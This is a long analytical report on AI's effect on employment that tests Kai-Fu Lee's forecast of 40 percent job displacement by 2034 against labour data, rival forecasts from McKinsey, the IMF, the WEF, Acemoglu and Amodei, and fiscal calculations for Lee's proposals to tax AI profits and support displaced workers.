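Over-hiring during the pandemic is another possible explanation. Technology employment "expanded sharply" in the early 2020s and then softened, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026). Firms that had hired too many programmers in 2021 would have hired fewer in 2023 even without AI. This explains some of the weakness in technology employment, but excluding computer occupations leaves the gap in the ADP records about the same, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

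A tax change affected the same firms. From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they spent the money. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on American developers had made no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year and owed tax on the other $900,000. Congress restored the full deduction for domestic research in 2025. If the tax rule were the main cause, the gap should have stopped widening by now and should have appeared mainly at technology firms.

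Offshoring is harder to separate from AI, because work that someone can do from another country is usually computer work. Remote work could also hurt beginners directly, since they learn less without colleagues nearby. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both ideas by looking at AI-exposed jobs that people must do on site, such as bank teller and receptionist. Employment of young workers declined in those jobs too. But when Lambert and Schindler accounted for remote work in data from online professional profiles and job advertisements, much of the link between AI and employment disappeared.

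Adjusting for education weakens the result most. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic disrupted many recent graduates' studies. In one version of the ADP analysis, employment of the most exposed young workers fell 18 percentage points behind that of the least exposed, but only 9 points behind after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. It is unclear which figure is better. If graduates are struggling because AI can now do graduate work, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

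The Economic Policy Institute doubts that AI is driving the weak labour market, because unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees, and those without are much less exposed to AI. This is a good argument about young people's overall difficulties. William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, as summarised by CIO Dive, similarly describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy in which firms keep their staff but recruit few others, which hurts young people most because they have no job to keep. But a general slowdown in hiring does not easily explain why occupations exposed to AI have done worse than others, including among jobs that do not require a degree.

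Finally, some of the decline began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it, as Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026) documented in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. In the ADP records, the most exposed young workers gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when office staff could work from home and waiters could not. They have since fallen back by about 30 points. The first 13 points only undid the pandemic gain, and were lost by the time ChatGPT appeared. The other 17 points were lost afterwards, leaving exposed workers well below their 2018–2019 position.

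Together, these checks make it likely that AI has reduced hiring of beginners in exposed occupations, but they don't establish by how much. No rival cause explains the whole pattern alone, though several combined could explain a good part of it.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

American technology firms announced 81,747 layoffs in the first quarter of 2026 and attributed nearly half to AI, according to Particle.news. If that means about 40,000 people, it is one in every 4,000 American workers. Lee's forecast, spread evenly over 15 years, would mean about 1.1 million job losses a quarter in the United States alone.

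These attributions are weak evidence, because a company chooses which reason to give. Investors would rather hear that a firm is becoming more efficient than that its sales are falling or its managers hired too many people. Franco Scapin, an analyst quoted by Particle.news, argues that companies use automation as a catch-all excuse. A firm may also dismiss people to pay for AI chips and data centres, and could then truthfully cite AI even though no machine does their work.

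Attributions can also understate AI's role. A company that wants to avoid bad publicity may call cuts caused by AI a restructuring. One that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce. A firm that loses customers to an AI-based competitor will probably attribute its layoffs to falling revenue.

Unemployment claims avoid some of these problems because they record job losses regardless of what the employer said about them. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses them to follow AI-related job loss in California. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees. This is an exception to the general pattern, in which hiring has fallen but dismissals have not risen. It deserves attention because many of the firms that adopt AI first are in California.

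### Why job losses can lag behind capability

AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effect on employment. One reason is that employers use AI for only some of the tasks it could do. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic compared the tasks people use its models for with those language models could in principle do, and found that actual use remained "a fraction of what's feasible". It also found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI.

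Small time savings are hard to turn into fewer jobs. The 3 percent that Danish workers saved is about 70 minutes in a 40-hour week. To cut one full-time post, an employer would need 34 people doing similar work and would have to redistribute their tasks. An AI agent that completes whole tasks can save more time, but the firm must first connect it to old databases, decide what it may do without permission and rewrite procedures that rely on a person at each step. During that period, the firm pays for both the software and the staff.

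Liability also slows the replacement of workers. If an AI agent wrongly rejects an insurance claim or misstates a company's accounts, the firm is still responsible, so it usually keeps someone with enough experience to spot mistakes to check and sign the work. This may be another reason why employment has held up better for experienced workers than for beginners, who used to prepare the drafts.

Even when a firm needs fewer people, it may not dismiss anyone for years. Dismissals cost money and damage morale, and a firm that later finds the software inadequate has to hire again. Leaving vacancies unfilled is easier. If 15 percent of a company's staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, the workforce shrinks by 39 percent in three years without layoffs (0.85³ = 0.61). Axios cites reports to the central bank that an IT services firm paused hiring while it considered using AI instead,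 and that other firms now require approval to fill a vacancy.

Freelancers have none of this protection, and AI affected them sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. Clients there could cut back without ending contracts or reorganising departments. The report also cites research that found sharp falls in demand for freelance writing and translation, but a 24 percent rise in demand for machine learning programming.

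These delays explain how AI could displace many workers later without having displaced many yet, but they do not show that it will. Firms may reorganise and find that cheaper work brings in more customers, in which case they will still need their staff.

### If Lee is right but early

If employers have begun to replace workers on the scale of Lee's forecast, signs should appear in roughly this order:

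| Expected sign | American evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Employers hire fewer beginners for exposed work | Yes, though AI's share of the blame is uncertain |
| Unemployed people in exposed occupations take longer to find work | Yes |
| Employers dismiss more people in exposed occupations | Not in ADP's records; possibly among graduates in California |
| Experienced workers lose ground as well | Not by June 2026 |
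| Exposed occupations shrink as a group | No; employment in the most exposed fifth has grown since 2022 |

The first two signs also fit a much milder outcome, in which AI removes some junior work and little else. Employers expect a mild effect. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports a survey in which more than 1,200 firms rated AI's effect on their hiring from 1 (a substantial decrease) to 5 (a substantial increase). The average was 2.7 for entry-level staff and 2.8 for experienced staff, both just below the neutral 3.

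The age of the affected workers will help distinguish the two outcomes, but only if researchers account for those workers getting older. People who could not get a first job at 24 in 2026 will be 32 in 2034, and many will lack the experience employers want. The gap will therefore spread to workers in their early thirties even if AI stops improving. A fall in employment among exposed workers in their forties would be much better evidence for Lee's forecast, because they already have experience and most have jobs.

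If Lee meant that 40 percent of jobs will actually be gone by early 2034, and almost none are gone yet, employers would have to cut more than 5 percent of today's jobs every year. In the United States that is about 9 million jobs a year, on top of the roughly 20 million people employers already lay off or discharge annually. Losses on that scale would be obvious in the monthly figures within a year or two, even if new jobs eventually made up for them.

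## Other forecasts to the mid-2030s

Most other forecasts of AI's effect on jobs over the next decade are far lower than Lee's, but few count the same thing. Some count jobs that AI will change, while others count work that employers will no longer need people to do. Two well-known estimates also give a figure of 40 percent, but with different meanings.

### Three meanings of 40 percent

Lee's 40 percent was the share of the world's jobs that machines would be able to do by early 2034. In January 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published almost the same number in *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, but as the share of the world's workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. The IMF figure has no deadline and includes people whom AI will probably help.

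The IMF's economists divided exposed occupations by how likely society is to leave the work to a machine. They expected AI to assist judges and surgeons, because mistakes in those jobs are serious and the training is long. They saw much less protection for clerks and telemarketers. In rich countries, about 60 percent of workers were in exposed occupations, and 33 percent were in exposed occupations with little protection. In low-income countries, the shares were 26 and 18 percent. The IMF's figure for exposed workers with little protection, which is the one that resembles Lee's, is therefore well below 40 percent.

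In *Agents, robots, and us* (November 2025), which covers only the United States, McKinsey estimated that existing technology, including some shown only in laboratories, could in theory automate 57 percent of work hours. Software agents could do 44 percent and robots 13 percent. McKinsey also sorted about 800 occupations by how automatable they were. Those in the most automatable group hold about 40 percent of American jobs, mostly in legal and administrative services. The firm wrote that its estimate was "not a forecast of job losses" and that adoption could take decades.

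McKinsey's 40 percent is more comparable to Lee's than the IMF's is, because it also describes what machines can do. If technology could already automate much of the work in 40 percent of American jobs in 2025, nine years before Lee's deadline, that supports his claim that he was too cautious, at least about the United States. But McKinsey expects people to keep guiding and checking the machines in these jobs, so many of those jobs are not displaceable in the strict sense.

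Radiology, one of Lee's examples in 2018, shows that employment can grow in an occupation exposed to AI. McKinsey reports that the number of radiologists in the United States grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024. The Mayo Clinic has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 while introducing hundreds of AI models to help analyse scans.

### How McKinsey gets from half of all hours to 11 million workers

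In September 2026 McKinsey published *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a forecast of what employers will do with automation. It estimates that by 2035 automation could reduce American demand for labour by the equivalent of 36 million jobs, while growth elsewhere creates about 41 million. About 11 million workers, or 7 percent, might have to change occupation, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how much it reduces their need for staff.

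These numbers are much smaller than McKinsey's estimate of the work that machines could take over. AI could automate more than half of American work hours over the next decade, according to Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey: Automation could absorb half of U.S. work hours*. But McKinsey assumes that in most of those hours the technology will support someone who keeps the job. Gioino (2026), in *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*, gives the share of automated hours for which employers would need fewer people. It runs from 36 percent for Asian workers to 41 percent for Latino workers, so the average is probably about 38 percent. If machines take over 55 percent of hours, the loss is

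0.55 × 0.38 = 0.21

or 21 percent of all hours, which is the figure Gioino reports. The United States has about 166 million jobs, and 21 percent of them is 35 million, close to McKinsey's 36 million.

McKinsey assumes that employers will use 38 percent of automated hours to reduce staff, and this share matters as much as any estimate of what AI can do. McKinsey expects machines to replace people mainly in standardised, low-stakes tasks that are easy to check, such as answering a routine question about a bill, and to assist people in tasks such as adjusting a patient's medication. The share will rise if AI becomes reliable enough for employers to trust it with the second kind of task. If 55 percent of hours are automated, employers would have to use 73 percent of those hours to reduce staff for 40 percent of all hours to disappear, about twice the share McKinsey assumes.

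The gap between 36 million jobs and 11 million workers has a different cause. An occupation can lose work to automation and gain work from economic growth in the same decade, and only people in occupations that shrink overall have to leave. Take an invented economy with 100 clerks and 100 nurses:

| | Clerks | Nurses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs' worth of work that automation removes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
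| Jobs' worth of work that growth adds | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| Change in jobs | −30 | +35 | +5 |
| Workers who must change occupation | 30 | 0 | 30 |

In this example, automation removes 60 jobs, but only 30 people have to change occupation, and total employment rises. It takes over the work of 20 nurses, but nobody has to leave nursing. If McKinsey's 11 million are the net losses in shrinking occupations, growth within the same occupations offsets the other 25 million. It would therefore be misleading to use the 11 million figure to estimate how much work AI will take over, or the 36 million figure to estimate how many people will have to change occupation.

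Some of the 11 million would move to a similar occupation, but an average of 770,000 people a year would have to move into a different occupational group, for example from retail to healthcare. That is 3.6 times the historical rate, according to Catlin and Kutcher (2026) in *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*. Gioino (2026), in *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*, notes that about 788,000 people a year made such moves between 2019 and 2022 without lasting damage. Catlin and Kutcher point out that the pandemic surge lasted only a year or two, but this one would last at least a decade.

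Many of these moves would be hard. Only about one worker in seven could move to a growing job with little retraining and no pay cut, and almost half would face large skill gaps, take lower pay or need additional credentials. A dishwasher has about 20 percent of the skills that a home health aide needs. Lower-paid workers are 7.6 times as likely as higher-paid ones to need a new occupation.

McKinsey and Lee disagree about who is most at risk. Ramírez and colleagues expect losses mainly in office support, retail and transport, and they expect management to grow. Lee thinks analysis and strategy are most at risk, and managers do a lot of both. McKinsey reasons that managers must exercise judgement and take responsibility for decisions. Lee agrees that AI "can't take accountability" (quoted by Ganglani), and he wants a human in charge of every consequential task. But one person directing many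 AI workers could replace several managers, so the number of management jobs could fall even if humans remain accountable.

The 41 million new jobs are the least certain part of McKinsey's forecast. They would come from rising demand for work such as care, from building infrastructure and AI, and from new kinds of jobs that Ramírez and colleagues say "we cannot yet imagine". If only three-quarters of the 41 million appeared, the country would lose about 5 million jobs overall instead of gaining 5 million.

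McKinsey has also not become more pessimistic as AI has improved, whereas Lee raised his forecast over the same period. In 2023 McKinsey predicted 12 million changes of occupation by 2030, or about 1.7 million a year. It now predicts 11 million by 2035, or about 1.1 million a year.

### What large employers expect

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026) came out the day after Lee's interview in Macau. It draws on the plans of more than 1,500 employers in 55 economies, which together have over 24 million workers. These employers expect 217 million new jobs and 128 million displaced ones by 2032, a net gain of 89 million.

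Those totals cover every major cause of change, including demography, trade and climate policy. Employers expect AI alone to create about 19 million jobs and displace 18 million, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026). The World Economic Forum estimates a net gain of 0.4 million jobs from AI.

The net gain of 89 million jobs amounts to 6 percent of employment, so the totals must refer to about 1.5 billion jobs, fewer than half of the world's 3.6 billion. All causes together would displace 8.6 percent of those jobs in five years, and AI alone would displace 1.2 percent. 中财网 reports that the same employers expect to use AI in 79 percent of roles by 2032. They evidently expect AI to change far more jobs than it eliminates.

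The previous edition, the *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, forecast that 92 million jobs would be displaced by 2030. Most of the increase from 92 to 128 million comes from a larger base of jobs covered. In the 2025 edition, the 170 million new and 92 million displaced jobs together equaled 22 percent of the jobs covered, which implies a base of about 1.2 billion. The displaced share rose only from 7.7 percent in that edition to 8.6 percent in the new one.

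The new edition contains another 40 percent figure, the share of workers' core skills that employers expect to change within five years, up from 39 percent in 2025. It could easily be misreported as a forecast about jobs.

Employers have been poor at predicting how AI will affect their staffing, even though they know their own plans better than outside forecasters do. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents to a global survey expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations, but a year later only 14 percent reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. Even so, 39 percent now expect reductions in the coming year. These employers have so far overestimated job losses, so the Forum's figure for AI could be too high as well.

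A better reason to think the survey-based forecast could be too low is that surveys of large existing firms capture almost none of what Lee calls industry-level disruption. A retailer can report that it plans to cut cashiers, but it will not report that a competitor it has never heard of will put it out of business. The surveys also stop in 2032, before the deadlines of Lee's and McKinsey's forecasts.

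### Acemoglu's 5 percent

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known low estimate. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he first estimated how much work AI would affect, then used that to estimate how much it would add to American productivity in ten years.

He started with the task ratings from "GPTs are GPTs". Weighting tasks by the wages that employers pay for them, he found that about 20 percent were exposed to AI. He then asked how many of these would be worth automating within ten years, and took his answer, 23 percent, from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues at MIT. The product is

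0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

or about 5 percent of tasks. Acemoglu estimated that AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 percent, so productivity would rise by only about 0.7 percent over the decade.

Svanberg and colleagues use a small bakery to illustrate work that is exposed to AI but not worth automating. Its five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year in wages, far less than it would cost to develop and run.

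That calculation suits a system built for one purpose. A business that wants a language model to answer customers' emails can rent one whose developer spreads the cost over millions of users. The 23 percent figure is therefore probably too low for office work today. The 20 percent figure is probably too low as well, because the ratings behind it predate useful AI agents.

The table shows the result with higher inputs. Two of them come from McKinsey, which estimated in 2025 that agents alone could automate 44 percent of work hours, and agents and robots together 57 percent. These estimates are not strictly comparable with Acemoglu's figure, which weights tasks by wages. The 50 and 80 percent are illustrations, since nobody has repeated the cost study for the whole economy with 2026 models.

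| Share of work that AI could do | 23 percent worth automating | 50 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent (Acemoglu) | 5 percent | 10 percent | 16 percent |
| 44 percent (agents) | 10 percent | 22 percent | 35 percent |
| 57 percent (agents and robots) | 13 percent | 29 percent | 46 percent |

Updating only the first input to 44 percent roughly doubles Acemoglu's result. To reach 40 percent, employers would have to find 91 percent of the automatable work worth automating within ten years with agents alone, or 70 percent with robots included. Lee mentions only language models and agents when explaining his larger number, so on these figures his forecast would require almost complete adoption, although better models could lower that requirement by raising the first input further.

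None of the results in the table is a share of jobs lost. Acemoglu counts both tasks that AI takes over and tasks in which it helps a worker, and he does not predict that 5 percent of workers will be dismissed. In December 2024 he told MIT News that AI would affect office work such as summarising data and recognising patterns, which he put at about 5 percent of the economy.

### The case for much larger losses

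Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Like Lee, he sells AI, and he did not publish a calculation. Unemployment was still around 4 percent when the first year ended, and the five-year period runs until May 2030.

His two numbers, half of entry-level office jobs lost and 20 percent unemployment, imply different amounts of job loss. There is no official count of entry-level office jobs in the United States, so this calculation assumes 20 million, about one job in eight. If half disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, the number of unemployed people would rise from 6.9 million to about 17 million, or 10 percent of the labour force. A rate of 20 percent would mean almost 35 million unemployed people,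 so many experienced or manual workers would have to lose their jobs too.

Amodei explained his reasoning in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He accepts that earlier machines created as much work as they removed, but argues that AI differs in its speed and breadth. A farm worker replaced by a tractor could move to a factory job that the tractor couldn't do, but a junior analyst replaced by AI will look for other office work that the same model will also be learning to do. He adds that developers quickly fix each new model's weaknesses, so people cannot rely on those weaknesses for long.

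Some forecasts that are much more optimistic overall lend some support to the argument about breadth. The World Economic Forum found that 44 percent of the roles most similar to a declining role are also likely to decline. Catlin and Kutcher suggest that administrative assistants, whose occupational group could lose 80 percent of its hours to automation, could become project managers. Tasks that assistants already do, such as planning, scheduling and documentation, make up about 58 percent of a project manager's work. But if AI can schedule and document well enough to replace assistants, it can also do those parts of a project manager's job.

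*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models an economy in which machines take over tasks in order of difficulty. Wages rise at first because people become more productive at the tasks that remain. Wages can keep rising if there is always enough harder work for people, but if there is a limit to how difficult human work can be, they eventually collapse, possibly even before machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh consider versions in which full automation takes 5 or 20 years, but these are assumptions, so the model cannot show which is likely. It does show that decades of harmless automation are weak evidence about what happens as machines approach the limit of human work.

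### Whether organisations can keep up

The high and low forecasts disagree most about how quickly organisations can change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, which include most of the strategy work on Lee's list.

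Lee raised his forecast because AI is progressing faster. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, that progress will speed up job losses only where AI's limited capability is what stops employers from replacing workers. Past technologies also spread slowly, which supports their view. According to McKinsey, electricity took more than 30 years to spread, and in 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its software in the cloud, which had been widely available since the mid-2000s.

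Amodei argues in his essay that if large companies are slow to reorganise, start-ups that need far fewer people can take their customers. Lee could make the same argument, and his example of the lending app works this way. The argument is strongest where starting a business is cheap and customers can switch easily, as in software or online retail. A new hospital or electricity company needs licences, buildings and years of preparation, however good its AI is. Fast job losses are therefore plausible in some industries, but the argument does not extend easily to 40 percent of all jobs, least of all worldwide.

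Employment figures so far support the slower view, though that could change if AI agents begin to reorganise work themselves. Kapoor and colleagues give no percentage, so their view cannot be compared numerically with the other forecasts.

### The forecasts in the same units

The table converts the other forecasts into jobs, using totals of 166 million jobs in the United States and 3.6 billion worldwide. Forty percent is about 66 million American jobs or 1.4 billion jobs worldwide. The forecasts have different deadlines, so the last column shows each share divided by the number of years the forecast covers. The Acemoglu row uses his share of tasks as a share of full-time jobs, and the Amodei row is based on an assumed total of 20 million entry-level office jobs.

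| Forecast | What it counts | Place and deadline | Share of jobs | Number of jobs | Share per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, 2019 | Jobs that machines could do | World, 2034 | 40% | 1.4 billion | 2.7% |
| IMF, 2024 | Jobs highly exposed to AI, for better or worse | World, no date | Almost 40% | 1.4 billion | No date |
| McKinsey, 2025 | Jobs in the most automatable occupations | United States, no date | 40% | 66 million | No date |
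| Ramírez and colleagues, 2026 | Gross loss of demand for labour | United States, 2035 | 22% | 36 million | 2.2% |
| Ramírez and colleagues, 2026 | Workers who must change occupation | United States, 2035 | 7% | 11 million | 0.7% |
| Ramírez and colleagues, 2026 | Jobs created minus jobs lost | United States, 2035 | +3% | +5 million | +0.3% |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Gross job losses from all causes | 1.5 billion jobs worldwide, 2032 | 8.6% | 128 million | 1.7% |
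| 中财网, on the same survey | Gross job losses from AI | 1.5 billion jobs worldwide, 2032 | 1.2% | 18 million | 0.2% |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Tasks that AI takes over or assists | United States, 2034 | 5% | 8 million | 0.5% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs | United States, 2030 at the latest | 6% | 10 million | 1.2% or more |

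## Lee's proposals for displaced workers and for companies

Lee has argued since 2017 that governments should tax the people and companies that profit from AI and use the money to support displaced workers. He has changed his mind about what those workers should do in return and how many countries could afford such support. More recently, he has advised companies to have a person direct their AI agents and answer for what the agents do.

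### From conditional welfare to a government salary

In his June 2017 newspaper column, Lee proposed a "conditional universal basic income". A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, but Lee's version was for people in financial need who trained for a new job or volunteered, for instance by taking an older person to the doctor. In *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income*, Lee argued that technology entrepreneurs who favoured unconditional payments imagined themselves as the recipients. He thought an entrepreneur might use the money to start a company, but a laid-off truck driver would more likely move to another job that machines were about to take.

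*AI Superpowers* discusses three common proposals: shorter working hours, retraining and redistribution. Lee considered the first two important but inadequate in the long run, according to Strategic Finance. Instead of a basic income, he proposed a "social investment stipend". In his essay *The Human Promise of the AI Revolution*, Lee (2018) described it as "a respectable government salary" for people who spend their time on care work, community service or education. People could qualify by raising young children, looking after an ageing parent, running an after-school programme or taking a class that turns a hobby into a career. McGregor reports that heavy taxes on the companies and individuals who grew rich from AI would pay for it. Lee gives no amount for the stipend in the essay and says that governments' ability to pay would depend on AI's economic effects.

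Lee may have been too pessimistic about retraining. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) cite research that finds American government training programmes have mixed results overall, but those that prepare people for industries with strong local demand produce large and lasting pay gains. Such programmes will help less if AI reduces demand for workers in most industries at once.

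In December 2026 Lee proposed that governments tax the wealth AI creates and give the money to displaced workers. Ganglani's article mentions no conditions, so it is unclear whether Lee still wants recipients to do something in return. He said "that balance sheet can work for most countries", but not for poor ones without "AI tycoons to tax". In 2017 he thought only the United States and China would have enough successful AI companies to pay for such a scheme.

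Some politicians have similar ideas. Fortune (2026) reports that Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, said the government was considering a basic income for workers in industries that AI threatens, and that he had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to fund one.

### Whether the sums work in a rich country

Suppose the United States pays each displaced worker $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for a single person. It also loses the taxes on their wages, a cost Lee pointed out in 2017. Payroll taxes alone are about 15 percent of pay, or $9,000 for a worker who earned $60,000. The table compares the total with the roughly $5.2 trillion the federal government collected in the 2025 fiscal year. The first two rows use McKinsey's estimates of how many workers will have to change occupation and how much work automation will remove, measured in jobs. The third uses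 40 percent of American jobs.

| People receiving payments | Payments | Lost payroll tax | Total | Share of federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | $165 billion | $99 billion | $264 billion | 5 percent |
| 36 million | $540 billion | $324 billion | $864 billion | 17 percent |
| 66 million | $990 billion | $594 billion | $1.6 trillion | 30 percent |

The last row assumes that all 66 million people are out of work at once, which is much worse than Lee's forecast of 20 to 25 percent unemployment. But $15,000 is hardly a "respectable" salary. Paying all 66 million people $40,000 each would cost $2.6 trillion, or half of federal revenue, though some would come back as tax. Paying only displaced workers is still much cheaper than a universal basic income. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year for everyone would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal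 spending apart from defence and interest.

The profits of today's AI companies could not cover the largest bill, $1.6 trillion. Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia together earned about $350 billion in the financial years that ended between June 2025 and January 2026, much of it from advertising and ordinary software. All of that money would pay for less than a quarter of the bill. The government would also have to tax the companies that use AI, which Lee had expected to make enormous profits too.

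Dynan and colleagues provide a way to estimate future profits. In their most disruptive scenario, AI makes the American economy 9 percent larger after a decade than it would otherwise be, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital, such as shareholders. In an economy of about $32 trillion, that is $2.9 trillion a year. They assume the government would collect only 15 percent of such income under current law, which taxes capital lightly. That comes to about $430 billion, enough for the 11 million but only half of what the 36 million would need.

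The government would need to take 55 percent of this extra income to pay for 66 million people. But the scenario assumes much smaller job losses. If employers stopped paying 66 million people $60,000 each, they would save another $4 trillion a year. If all of that became taxable profit, a 23 percent tax on the combined $6.8 trillion would be enough. So the United States could probably afford Lee's plan even with very large job losses, if most of the wage savings became taxable profit.

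### Countries without AI companies

Kenya has a much smaller tax base. About 21 million people there work outside small-scale farming, and the tax authority collected about $20 billion in the year to June 2025. If machines displaced 40 percent of these workers, 8.4 million people would need support. The American payment of $15,000 is about a sixth of national income per person, and an equivalent payment in Kenya would be about $400 a year. The payments would cost $3.4 billion, or 17 percent of tax revenue, compared with 19 percent for the payments alone in the American example.

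The bills are similar in proportion, but much of the profit from replacing Kenyan workers would go to AI companies abroad. Kenya could charge its 16 percent value-added tax on AI services from foreign suppliers, but if its firms spent $1 billion a year on them, the tax would raise only $160 million, about 5 percent of the bill. Kenya could also tax local employers on what they save in wages. This tax would not help when a foreign company replaces a Kenyan call centre with software, because the wages and the employer's profits both leave the country.

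Lee described this problem in 2017 and expected it to get worse as poor countries' populations grew. He thought most countries would have to become economic dependents of the United States or China, accepting welfare subsidies in return for letting the richer country's AI companies keep profiting from their users. The Kenyan payments would cost about a third of 1 percent of the $990 billion in the American example. Supporting many such countries would cost far more, but the main obstacle is political, since American voters would have to agree to support displaced workers abroad as well as at home.

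### Objections to taxing and paying

Owners of capital can move it to countries with lower taxes. Dynan and colleagues warn that unless governments coordinate, a higher tax on capital will raise less money and do more damage to growth. One alternative they discuss is a tax on spending, which wealthy owners would pay when they spend their money. Another is for the public to own shares in companies. When a company shifts profits abroad to reduce its taxes, it does so to benefit its shareholders, and these would include the government.

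Some Chinese proposals would tax employers that replace workers. In June a former senior official, Jiang Xiaojuan, suggested an "AI substitution tax", according to Caixin's *Former Chinese Official Proposes ‘AI Tax’ to Buffer Job Shocks* (2026). Wang Yan and Wu Yijun of Boston University, writing in the Chinese business outlet Yicai in November, would base such a tax on changes in a firm's profits, value added and wage bill instead of the number of AI agents it uses. They would also reward firms that find displaced staff new jobs. Countries without AI companies could use this tax too. But it may miss what Lee calls industry-level disruption, because a start-up that takes customers from an older firm never employed the workers who lose their jobs.

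Taxable profits could also be much smaller than the lost wages. Suppose a company saves $60,000 by replacing a worker, and competition forces it to pass two-thirds of that on to customers through lower prices. That leaves $20,000 in profit, and a $15,000 payment would take 75 percent of it. The investor Vinod Khosla argues in Fortune (2026) that falling prices will also make payments go further. He predicts that by 2040, $10,000 could buy more than a $100,000 income can today, including housing. This is more plausible for legal advice or software than for housing, since AI can't create more land in a crowded city.

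Deciding who qualifies is a more practical difficulty. Dynan and colleagues note that it could be very hard to tell whether AI caused a particular job loss. A payment for displaced workers would also miss many of the young people whom AI seems to have affected most so far, because they never got the jobs.

Lee made the best-known objection to paying people who have lost their jobs. He told IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that many people who received government money instead of work would feel that life had no meaning, which could lead to depression, substance abuse and suicide. Many Americans share his concern. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 people in which 67 percent thought a future where robots do most jobs would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity, while 21 percent thought it would be mostly good. More respondents favoured guaranteed public jobs (39 percent)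 than a universal payment (31 percent).

They also cite an experiment in a refugee camp, where work improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone did. Two-thirds of those with work were willing to continue temporarily without pay. But a German study found that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, even though they still had no job. The researchers' explanation is that society expects pensioners not to work. If so, part of the harm of unemployment comes from its stigma, and a stipend that society respected might prevent some of it. This supports Lee's 2018 proposal over an unconditional payment.

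### Why Lee wants a person in charge

Lee said in December that AI "can't take accountability" because a company can only unplug it or delete it, and he does not expect better models to change this. He therefore advises companies that every consequential task needs "a human that is orchestrating these AI workers" and who answers to managers, the board and shareholders. Xinhua's *新华访谈丨对话李开复* (2026) had made the same point a week earlier in its full headline, which says that the age of AI needs people who can "manage AI".

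Techsauce's *The first AI Native from Dr. Kai-Fu Lee* describes how this would work. The chief executive gives one person a goal, such as raising a product's sales by 30 percent, along with a budget, a set of AI agents, and one or two human colleagues. That person makes the decisions and takes the credit or the blame. 01.AI's page for the book *AI Native* calls such people "micro-CEOs" and advertises the company's services for equipping them. Lee therefore has a commercial interest in this advice.

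Lee expects the new structure to remove layers of management. He told the Techsauce audience that some managers would become micro-CEOs, some would coach people, and others would help with the transition until it ended. Those who mainly pass on instructions and chase up tasks would become obsolete.

The need for accountability is a good reason to keep some people in charge, but not necessarily many. A company is already legally responsible for what its machines do, and a single executive can answer for a whole department. Shareholders can hold that executive to account even if no one reviews each decision.

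### How many people it takes to direct the agents

The number of these jobs depends on how closely people have to check the agents. Wang and Wu argue that in critical work, a reviewer must be able to judge independently and take over, and that clicking "confirm" does not count as a review. Suppose each agent makes 20 consequential decisions a day and a person needs five minutes to check one. A reviewer working eight hours a day can then supervise about five agents. If only two of each agent's daily decisions need checking, the same person can supervise 48.

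If agents replaced 66 million American workers one for one, supervising them would provide about 14 million jobs in the first case and 1.4 million in the second. More reliable agents would need less checking, so the number of these jobs could shrink as AI improved.

Lee answers that the economy could become 5 to 10 times larger, Techsauce reports. If each person supervises five agents, about five times as much work would create enough supervising jobs to replace all 66 million. But to grow fivefold in 30 years, the economy would have to grow by about 5.5 percent a year, far faster than the United States has grown over any comparable period in recent history. In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, AI makes the economy only 35 percent larger after three decades than it would otherwise be.

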